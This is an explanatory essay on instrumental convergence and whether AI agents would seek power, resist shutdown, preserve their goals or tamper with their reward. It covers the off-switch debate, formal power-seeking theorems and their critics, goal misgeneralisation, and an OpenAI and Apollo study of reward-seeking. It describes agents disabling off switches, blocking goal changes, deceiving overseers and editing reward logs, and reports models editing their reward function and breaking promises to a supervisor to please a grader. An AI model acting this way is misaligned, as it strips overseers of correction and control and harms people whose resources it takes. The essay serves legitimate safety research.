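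This follows because the button in his problem is free. Suppose instead that the coffee is worth V points, the risk of shutdown is 1%, and preventing the shutdown costs c points. If the robot does nothing, it earns 0.99 × V on average. If it prevents the shutdown, it earns V − c. Prevention is the better choice only when:

c < 0.01 × V

For a coffee worth 100 points, the robot would press a button that deducted half a point but not one that deducted 2 points. Even a tiny risk justifies pressing a button that deducts nothing.

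Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, did not dispute the mathematics but objected that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He later compared this to building cars without brakes. A safeguard raises c in the inequality. Making c large enough is easy for the coffee robot, because it can never gain more than V by preventing a shutdown. If the robot loses 200 points for harming a human and gains 100 for the coffee, it will not press the button even if it is certain that the human would otherwise switch it off.

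A fixed penalty is less dependable when the agent has more to gain by preventing shutdown. A penalty of 1,000 arms would stop the arms agent from disabling its off switch in a run of 100 steps, where preventing shutdown is worth at most 366 arms, but not in a run of 1,000 steps, where it can be worth 9,000. The penalty would also have to cover every way of avoiding shutdown. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who took LeCun's side, suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that too.

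Zador's main objection was that killing people is dangerous for a robot because they may retaliate. Suppose that pressing the button carries a risk r that someone stops the robot before it delivers the coffee. Pressing the button then earns (1 − r) × V on average, which is better than 0.99 × V only if r is below 1%. This is a good reason to doubt that violence is usually the best way to avoid shutdown. But as Russell said, it does not refute his claim about a problem in which nobody can retaliate.

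LeCun also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. This is correct for a robot that has to fetch one cup, but the arms agent's task never ends, because each additional arm earns another point.

LeCun also replied that people must be able to add new terms to a machine's objective when it behaves badly. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that the company had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example partly supports both men. Facebook did correct its mistake, but its software could not foresee or resist the correction. The argument about preserving goals concerns agents that can do both, and such agents would have reason to prevent the changes LeCun proposed.

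Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that the disagreement was mainly about whether people can make machines' objectives match human values. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence.

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, defends LeCun's position better than he did. It distinguishes a simple machine with a cup holder, built only to bring coffee, from a general servant that can carry out new requests. The simple machine might spill coffee on someone's ankle, but it can't plan a way to disable its owner. The servant has to work out many things nobody tells it, such as whose coffee to bring and that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills. With the same understanding, it might also recognise that a delivery that kills someone is not a success.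 But an agent can understand a request perfectly and still aim at something else, so this defence depends on what the servant's objective is.

### When the argument does not apply

The argument needs an agent with effective options as well as a long horizon. If nothing the arms agent does can change its 1% risk of shutdown, it can't gain the 9,000 arms that prevention may be worth. The agent must also be able to recognise its options, so its picture of the world has to include the off switch and the people who might use it. Arbital judged in 2016 that machine learning was well short of this sort of understanding. That is no longer a safe assumption about models that can break into another company's systems to find the answers to a test.

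The agent must also have no other value or penalty that outweighs the benefit. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most other goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another that best achieves its goal by destroying itself so that a more capable agent with the same goal can take over.

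A limited goal may not limit an agent's use of resources, as with the arms agent whose target was exactly 40. Bostrom's example is an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and then keeps using resources to check the count. It has no reason to stop unless checking has a downside or it has something better to do. According to Arbital, an agent should therefore use few resources if it has both a task it can finish with limited effort and a penalty for its wider effects on the world.

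The surroundings matter as well as the goal. *Toy model* describes a small imaginary world in which robots push boxes onto a marked square, watched by two overseers. One has a remote control that turns robots off, and the other has a remote control that changes their goals. The post compares four robots. One earns a reward for every box on the square, one has exactly the opposite goal, one wants a single box there, and one wants to keep the overseers safe. The world also contains winged shoes, which make their wearer faster, and a crystal ball, which helps to predict what others will do.

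When each robot is alone with the overseers, the post finds only mild support for convergence, because so much depends on the details. But when all four robots share the world and the overseers sometimes press buttons at random, three of the robots would use the shoes and the crystal ball to attack the overseers and take their remote controls. Even the protective robot would kill one overseer, to use that overseer's remote control against the other robots and keep the surviving overseer safe.

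The post reaches these conclusions by reasoning and does not run the robots as programs. Its world contains tools that almost any robot could use, so it can show how convergence might arise but not how often. TurnTrout's *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* criticises both sides of the coffee debate for missing a similar point. Russell had described one problem in which disabling a human was optimal, and LeCun had replied that nobody would build such a machine. TurnTrout argues that they should have asked how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given a particular environment and a range of objectives the agent might have.

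## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what critics deny

Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, has tried to answer that question with theorems. An earlier model by two other researchers starts from the simpler question of what an agent would do with a part of the world it doesn't care about. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but deny that it shows AI systems will seize power.

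### Taking resources from places an agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into regions. The agent's score is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region. The agent also has resources, such as fuel or machines, and can do more when it has more of them. If the agent gives every state of a region the same value, it is indifferent to that region and can gain from acting there only by getting resources to use elsewhere.

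Suppose the arms agent collects arms in a city and is indifferent to a nearby farming valley. With its own fuel, it can collect at most 40 arms. Emptying the valley's fuel tanks uses 10 units of fuel and yields 30, and the extra 20 units would let it collect 60 arms in all. The best strategy therefore includes taking the fuel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that, in general, if resources from a region the agent is indifferent to would make possible a better result than it could otherwise get, and taking them causes it no lasting loss, then the agent takes something from that region under every optimal strategy.

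A mild concern for the valley may not protect it. Suppose the difference between the valley's best and worst states is worth 15 arms to the agent, and taking the fuel gains it 20. The agent still takes the fuel. If the difference is worth 25 arms, the theorem no longer determines what the agent will do.

Another of their examples is a world made of bits. Each region is a row of cells that show 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It scores a point for each 1 in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares only about a region that reads 0000. If it uses only that region, it has to burn two cells to change the other two, and scores 2. If it burns four cells in a neighbouring region instead, it can change all four zeros and score 4.

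The neighbours would not be safe even if the agent did care about their region. If it valued a 1 equally in both places, it would burn the neighbours' zeros or change them to ones, and neighbours who liked the pattern 0101 would lose it either way.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the reassuring suggestions that powerful AI systems would leave people alone, because space contains far more energy than the earth, or would trade with them. In the model, the agent can take resources from both space and the earth, as long as the earth's resources yield more than the agent uses to get them. An average square metre of land holds about 100 million joules in plant matter, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. The agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

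The model assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy, which would require near-omniscience in the real world. It also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes the agent's own shutdown awkward to represent. Turner's theorems deal with shutdown more directly.

### Power as an average over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ, the formula is:

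power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward any policy could earn under R starting from s. The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

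Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave s, then V(s) = R(s)/(1 − γ), and the formula reduces to the average of R(s), which is 1/2. If the agent can instead move from s to any of three states and stay there, it will choose the one with the highest reward, which averages 3/4. s has more power in the second case because an agent could do well from it under more reward functions.

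### Why most rewards favour staying on

Suppose an agent has two buttons. "Stop" leads to Off, a terminal state (one the agent can never leave). "Continue" leads to a junction, where the agent can choose among three more terminal states, A, B and C. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, so the reward from its single step at the junction doesn't affect the average.

There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four terminal states. Off gets the 4 in six of them, and the agent should then press Stop. In the other 18, the highest reward is at A, B or C, so it should press Continue. Swapping rewards shows why the second group is larger:

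| Change | Off | A | B | C | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Stop |
| Swap Off with A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Continue |
| Swap Off with B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Continue |
| Swap Off with C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Continue |

Every arrangement that favours stopping has three partners like these that favour continuing, and no two arrangements that favour stopping share a partner. The same is true for any four different rewards.

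Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about the states, or cycles of states, in which an agent can end up. Suppose relabelling some states turns one set of these outcomes into part of a larger set. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is often a single terminal state, so most permutations favour avoiding it when the agent has several other places to end up. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

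The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent always knows which one it is in and follows an optimal policy. "Most" means most permutations of a reward function, each counted equally, whether or not anyone would build an agent with that reward.

The result about shutdown also depends on the agent's horizon. An agent that maximises only its next reward compares Off with the junction, and if rewards are random, each is better half the time. Turner and colleagues' proof covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, the longest possible horizon.

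Even a far-sighted agent doesn't always benefit from moving to the state with more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. Similarly, a traveller can reach more places from a central station than from a local stop, but going to the station is a detour if a direct bus to work leaves from the local stop.

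### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's power by the best policies it knows about instead of the best that exist. Some policy would let anyone choose next week's winning lottery ticket, but they point out that it would be odd to say that everyone therefore has the power to win. One of their examples has five terminal states, two of which are almost impossible to find. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it learns how to reach the three easy states, and would be 5/6 if it could reach all five. An agent that knows only the easy states gains power by moving towards them, even where an optimal agent would gain more by heading for the hidden ones.

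In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the main result to "retargetable" decision-makers, which need not be optimal but can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters, such as their reward function. Suppose the agent with two buttons presses the wrong one a tenth of the time. Over the 24 arrangements, it continues 90% of the time in the 18 cases where continuing is optimal and 10% of the time in the other six, or 70% of the time overall. Most rewards still lead it to avoid Off, despite its mistakes.

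Turner has nevertheless come to doubt arguments from optimal policies. A critic told him that the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. The best possible human brain, for instance, would probably contain vast knowledge at birth, which doesn't help predict what actual people do. Turner at first defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, but later wrote that the critic had been right. He still thinks the theorems may be informative about the goals that a system represents internally and uses in planning, as distinct from the rewards that trained it.

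### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that power would be useful and that agents will pursue it. He argues that predictions of disaster need a third claim, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He observes that hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because the odds are poor but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

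One informal argument for the third claim is that people will build AI systems with the wrong goals, and that such systems will seek control. Thorstad replies that a slightly wrong goal would not be enough. The system would have to treat disempowering people as far less harmful than it is, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm, which he calls rapid swamping. He grants that training can produce flawed goals, but sees no good evidence that the flaws will be that large, particularly in systems that understand what people mean.

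Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem instead. The first is that it concerns shutdown. It might show that an AI system that wants to take over would resist being switched off, but not that AI systems will want to take over. Turner and colleagues suggest that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they present this as a conjecture and say the theorem doesn't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Power in their sense can serve any goal, and Thorstad notes that an agent might use it to save the whales.

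A defender could answer that people hold the off switch, so an agent that wants to stay on has a reason to take it from them. This connects shutdown with control over people, but whether the agent acts on that reason depends on the costs, risks and competing values in its situation, and the theorem includes none of these.

Thorstad's second objection is that counting outcomes can also imply that agents will choose shutdown. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. In the two-button example, suppose Stop leads to a Dreamland of 100 states. There are now 103 places to end up, and for random rewards the best one is in Dreamland about 97% of the time. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could make most agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent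 would treat Dreamland much like Off, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

The best reply is to count only differences that an agent's goal could plausibly depend on. Very few goals would depend on the difference between one sheep and the next, while many would depend on whether the world had more steel or more medicine. I think this reply is right, but it requires an assumption about what agents want, and the theorem's main attraction was that it seemed to need none.

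Thorstad also objects that permuting an agent's values doesn't show how that agent will behave. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the number of criminal permutations without making him more dangerous. Similarly, although 18 of 24 arrangements favour continuing, training doesn't necessarily have a 75% chance of producing one of them.

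Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They write that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to encourage power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information", and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that avoid the bad kinds of power-seeking. Counting permutations cannot establish this last claim, because it concerns how designers work and what training produces.

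### Desires drawn at random

Some of these objections would matter less if nobody had any information about an agent's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers this case by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. Each possible course of history gets a random value, independent of the others. Gallow proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. This applies to complete plans too, so there is only an even chance that Sia prefers a particular plan that involves gathering resources to a particular plan that doesn't.

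With three or more options, Gallow finds a few weak biases, including one towards options that leave less to chance. The value of an option with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so it tends to be middling, while a predictable option is more often the best or the worst. In one example with three options, Sia chooses the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

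Another bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of ten days and ends when Sia takes one. If she values the ten prizes at random, the first day's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait.

Gallow warns that this is not a bias towards survival. In another game, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If she plays and lives, she faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with roulette, so random desires will probably lead her to play. An outcome can also be unlikely even when the bias favours it. If someone has to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

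Critics of Gallow's argument reply that it leaves out the actions the thesis is about, those that put an agent in a better position later. They also object to comparing complete plans in pairs, because almost all of the best plans could begin by acquiring better technology even if each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one.

Suppose an agent starts at zero on a number line and has ten steps to get as close as possible to a target somewhere between −100 and 100. At each step it can move one unit left, move one unit right or stay still. It can also spend the first step on an upgrade that makes every later move ten units long. The agent can get at most 10 units from zero without the upgrade and 90 with it. The upgrade is the better first step for every target more than 15 units from zero, which is 85% of them, although it doesn't increase the number of moves available at each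 step.

But this advantage depends on the agent caring about distance. If it gave every whole number an unrelated random value, as it would in Gallow's model, the upgrade would not help. The agent could reach 21 numbers without it and only 19 with it, because its longer moves skip the numbers in between. Critics have also questioned this part of the model, since similar situations usually have similar values under real goals. An agent that wants arms values 5,001 of them about as much as 5,000.

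Neither side has a natural way to choose goals at random. Gallow's method leaves out the structure that makes tools useful, while someone had to build that structure into the number line. Gallow also notes that an upgrade may make the future less predictable, which would give an agent with random desires a reason not to upgrade.

### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goal

Gallow does find support for one item on Bostrom's list, that agents will tend to preserve their desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose the first prize. This gives three possible histories, two in which she keeps her desires and one in which she changes them. If the histories have independent random values from the same distribution, the one in which she changes her desires is best a third of the time, so she keeps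 them in two cases out of three.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that changes its goal no longer has the old one, so it doesn't violate this requirement by ceasing to pursue it. Someone who gives up the goal of running a marathon isn't irrational for skipping the next day's training.

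The argument is plausible about what rationality requires, but the arms agent doesn't need to follow any such requirement. It chooses whatever it expects to bring in the most arms, and a new reward would lead it to collect fewer. If its designers plan to change its reward on Friday, it decides what to do before then, while it still aims at arms, so it prevents the change. The timing problem matters more for a system that doesn't plan this way, since rationality alone wouldn't make it keep its goal.

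### Whether the thesis predicts anything

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) objects that writers have defined the thesis too vaguely for it to make meaningful predictions, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo considers even the most charitable reading of the thesis a poor guide to how AI systems behave. The post also criticises people who apply the thesis to the Hugging Face break-in. Arepo doesn't claim to be an expert and calls the post a work in progress.

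This complaint has some merit, because Bostrom doesn't say how wide his "wide range" of goals and situations is. A supporter can count a model that seizes access as evidence for the thesis and explain away one that doesn't by saying it had an unusual goal. The theorems are precise, but they get that precision by specifying the goals and the environment in advance.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a formal analysis to reach a more moderate conclusion. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. For instance, freezers would give the arms agent more power than computers would, but computers would give the pi agent more power than freezers would, so we could not predict which a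 power-seeking agent would want without knowing its goal.

Some versions of the thesis can still be tested. Researchers could assign many unrelated goals, one per agent, in the same environment, give the agents a way to disable the off switch, and vary the length of the run. If the informal argument describes those agents, more of them should disable the switch in long runs than in short ones. It would count against the argument if the rates were the same, or if the agents that disabled the switch had only a few of the goals.

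### Seeking power without a good reason

All these arguments concern agents that seek power because it helps with something else. In *Intrinsic power-seeking*, Turner suggests that trained AI agents might also come to prefer power for its own sake. If gaining money or access repeatedly helps an agent succeed in training, training reinforces whatever in the agent led it to seek them. The agent might then seek them even when they don't help with its task.

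One reader replied that this still sounds instrumental. An agent that has usually succeeded by gaining power may overestimate how much power it needs. A deadline could help separate these cases from sound instrumental reasoning. An agent that keeps collecting money it knows it can't spend in time either has a bad habit or values money for its own sake. To find out which, researchers could tell it plainly that the money is useless and see whether it stops.

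If Turner is right, an agent may seek power even when power would not help it. Gallow's results and the timing problem both concern what a rational agent would do, so neither rules this out. Turner presents it as a possibility, and confirming the mechanism would require evidence from trained systems.

### The arms agent as a favourable case

Many of the objections don't apply to the arms agent because its goal is known, so nobody has to permute its rewards or guess how training chose them. The agent has no reason to enter Off, where it acquires no arms, or a Dreamland of 100 states, where it would acquire none either.

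It also has both of the extreme flaws that Thorstad describes. Its reward gives no weight to harm, which is the least weight it could give to disempowering people without rewarding it. A fixed penalty for harm would not remove the second flaw, because the reward for enough extra arms would still outweigh the penalty.

A goal without an upper limit also makes long shots attractive. Suppose the agent can either acquire 5,000 arms for certain or try to take control of a country's hospitals, which has a 1% chance of yielding a million arms and otherwise yields none. The attempt yields 10,000 arms on average, so the agent makes the attempt. If its reward stopped rising at 5,000 arms, the attempt would be worth only 50 points on average, and the agent would take the certain option.

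Even here, whether an agent that wants power tries to seize it depends on what it can do. If its chance of success were 0.1% instead of 1%, the attempt would yield 1,000 arms on average, and the agent would do better to leave the hospitals alone.

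## Whether a trained system would pursue its reward literally

The calculations about hospitals and off switches assume that the arms agent's goal is to acquire arms. Its designers rewarded it for acquiring arms, but rewards, goals and instructions are different things.

### Instructions, rewards and goals

An instruction is text, such as "acquire as many arms as you can", that a trained system reads as input. A reward is a number used to change the policy during training, and the system may never see it. A goal is what the trained system pursues across many situations. A user can change an instruction in seconds, but changing a goal usually takes more training.

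In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host asked why designers can't simply tell an agent to make the world better. Cohen, an AI safety researcher, answered that a reinforcement learning program has actions and observations, and that there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions that fit its meaning. Language models now turn sentences into actions fairly well, but they learned this in training. Whether a model follows an instruction still depends on the goals and habits its training produced.

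Suppose that during training the arms agent could get arms only by writing to hospitals, and that the facility logged each arm and a member of staff read the log every week and approved the points. An agent could then score highly because it pursued arms, a high number in the log, or the staff's approval, or because it had learned a habit of writing to hospitals. To tell these explanations apart, the designers would need situations in which they predict different behaviour.

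| What the agent pursues | A hospital offers an arm that nobody will log | The agent can edit the log | Hospitals now answer only the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Collects it | Leaves the log alone | Phones |
| The number in the log | Ignores it | Raises the number | Phones |
| The staff's approval | Collects it only if the staff will hear about it | Raises the number only if the staff won't notice | Phones |
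| Writing to hospitals | Writes letters as usual | Leaves the log alone | Keeps writing letters |

No single test would show for certain what an agent pursues. An agent that pursues arms might also raise the number if a low score would lead the designers to replace it, and one that pursues the number might leave the log alone because it suspects a trap. The designers could learn more by changing what the agent believes. If they convinced it that the staff would now approve of shorter reports instead of more arms, only an agent that pursued approval would have a direct reason to write shorter reports.

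The four agents also pose different dangers. The first may take arms from living people. The second can earn reward without touching anyone, but may resist people who try to correct the log. The third has reason to deceive the staff, and the fourth will mostly inconvenience hospitals.

### Keys, chests and goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended goal in new ones. One of Thorstad's examples is an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In training, collecting keys helped it open more chests, and it came to pursue keys as well as chests. When researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

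Suppose each training level has two keys and ten chests, every chest uses up a key, and the agent earns a point per chest. It should pick up every key it sees, so an agent that values keys for their own sake scores as well as one that values them only for opening chests. In a new level with ten keys and two chests, only two keys are useful, but the agent that values keys for their own sake still collects all ten.

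The reward was correct throughout, since the designers wanted the agent to open chests and rewarded it for doing so. An agent that games its specification scores well, but the key collector scores badly in the new level. Rewriting the reward function wouldn't help unless the designers also added training levels in which keys were plentiful.

The same fault can occur without reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. An arms agent trained entirely on donor letters might learn to pursue signed consent forms, and keep collecting them after the programme had all the arms it needed.

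Thorstad thinks such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. When he asked GPT-4o about collecting keys without opening chests, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests. He also notes that many of the known cases involve very simple systems, which is fair, although simple games also limit how much harm an agent can do.

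### Two lessons from the paperclip story

Goal misgeneralisation is also central to a dispute about the paperclip maximiser. In the popular version, somebody tells a machine to make paperclips and forgets to mention any limits, and the lesson, as with King Midas, is that people should be careful what they ask for. Bostrom's 2003 paper supports a similar reading, because it describes well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing the machine's goals.

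Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that he intended a different lesson. In his version, the designers try to give the machine a goal other than making paperclips, but its training leaves it with a goal that looks arbitrary to them, such as making as many tiny objects of a certain shape as possible. The objects might happen to resemble paperclips.

The two versions call for different precautions. In the popular version, the factory owner could have prevented the disaster with a more careful request, or with a machine that worked out what the owner meant. In Yudkowsky's version, even a perfect request would not have helped, because the machine never adopted it as a goal. The arms example fits the popular version, since the designers chose to count arms. It would fit Yudkowsky's if they had rewarded successful transplants and the agent had come to pursue arms anyway.

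### "It would understand what we meant"

A common objection to such stories is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. In an exchange about curing cancer, Thorstad gave GPT-4o only the goal of a fast cure. The model's replies rejected giving everyone tumours and added considerations he had left out, stating that its goal would be to "eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently".

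One conversation can show that a model can recognise what is wrong with a plan, but not how often it would answer this way or what it would do if it had a laboratory and a deadline. Thorstad's question also presented the terrible plan and asked GPT-4o to judge it, which is easier than noticing the same fault in its own plan. Russell had published the example in 2019, so GPT-4o may well have learned the expected answer from its training text.

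The usual reply, as with the coffee-fetching servant, is that an agent can understand what people meant without doing it. A swindler, for example, has to understand very well what his victims want. Something besides understanding has to make the agent act as people intended.

Developers of language models try to supply this with training. They reward a model for responses that fit what users and developers intend, so the model's understanding of intentions affects its score. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. They found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

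This largely answers the reply, because it shows that developers can connect a model's understanding to its behaviour, and that the connection can extend to tasks they didn't train on. But a benchmark also has a grader, so a model can score highly either by doing what people intend or by doing what it thinks the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what people intend.

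### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce the second kind of model. Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power appeared earlier, argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. He pointed out that the learning algorithm takes reward as an input and uses it to make some behaviour more likely. Many people had assumed that a capable reinforcement learning agent would pursue reward by definition.

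When the arms agent wrote to a hospital and received a point, the update raised its estimate of the value of writing to hospitals. The update did not give it a desire for points. If its decision depended on recognising a hospital and a free courier, training strengthened its tendency to act when it recognised both.

Turner disputes the argument that training, because it selects for agents that get a lot of reward, should eventually produce agents that want reward. He replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent earns a point only when it reaches a certain door, and the door is the only red object around. Training then equally favours wanting the point, the door and red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim.

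Turner also argues that an agent with some other goal has a reason to avoid becoming a reward-seeker. Someone may refuse a drug they know would feel wonderful, because addiction would change what they care about. Similarly, an agent that wants arms and finds a button that delivers reward can predict that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of acquiring arms. Here, the argument about preserving goals counts against reward tampering. But Turner also quotes his colleague Quintin Pope's remark that such an agent would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone else from using it to change the agent's values.

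Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had been thinking of a robot that knows nothing about rewards when its training begins, but a language model has already read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning. Early in training it may reason that a certain answer will score well, and if the answer does score well, training can strengthen that way of reasoning. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to a finished task and tries to influence the signal itself.

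As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. He says nearly all the cheating that researchers observe in current models is specification gaming. A model that copies the expected answers into its code passes a test in an unintended way, and it could do that without having the reward signal as a goal.

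### Cohen and Hutter's argument that it would

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two forms of reward tampering. An agent can change the reward function, as the arms agent would if it rewrote the rule to give ten points per arm. It can also corrupt the information the function receives, for instance by placing a photograph of full shelves in front of the camera that counts arms.

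In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do something of the second kind, even if its reward were never mistaken. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument for general readers in The Conversation, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

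The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. So far the reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera records. The agent can test which one determines the reward by putting a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. When it does, its reward is 1 whatever the box displays, so it learns to pursue the number the camera records.

The agent could gain far more from the test than it risks losing. As a rough example, suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the reward depends on what the camera sees, covering the box gains 0.4 points a step, or about 400 in total. If the test goes wrong, the agent loses at most one step's reward, which is 0.6. Even if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of only 1%, the expected gain is 4, so the test is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the probability falls below about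 0.15%.

The danger to people arises because the agent then tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Asteroids or people might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make such damage slightly less likely, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to compete with humanity for all the energy it can get.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about an environment it doesn't know.
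2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It isn't strongly biased from the start towards the explanation its designers intended, in this case that the number on the box is what matters.
4. An experiment to separate the two explanations costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it.
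6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

Cohen accepts that the argument would not apply to some agents. A program that has seen only chessboards would probably violate the third assumption, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than one about the memory of a computer that simulates chess. He expects this exception not to cover agents that work in the real world and have to model it in detail.

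Turner objects to the argument's starting assumption that the agent already chooses its actions to maximise future reward. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well in any other way. For example, an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games can do well only by using early rewards to find out what counts as success and then pursuing that. He argues that an agent that has learned this method in games would at least consider it elsewhere and would find that it works.

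The reply is convincing about the games but less so about everything else. A person can learn what scores points in a new game and pursue it single-mindedly for an hour without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard or anything outside the game. How far such a habit spreads depends on the training, so argument alone can't settle the dispute. In a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) maintains that training agents to maximise long-term reward gives them an incentive to secure complete control over that reward.

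### The OpenAI and Apollo Research study

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published a way to measure one part of this question. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

In one of the researchers' transcripts, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. Asking a model about its motives wouldn't work well, and neither would stating the grader's preference in the prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fictional news articles, company memos and other documents, and trained models on them as ordinary text. The documents described what graders and other authorities prefer, but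 never how an AI model behaves.

Each test used two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other learned the reverse. Teaching only the grader's preference had proved ambiguous, because a model might assume that everyone else shared it. Giving the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences forced the model to side with one of them.

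The study mainly tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots favored the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. Results for conflicts between two of those other authorities changed comparatively little over the run.

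Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the reverse. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
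|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

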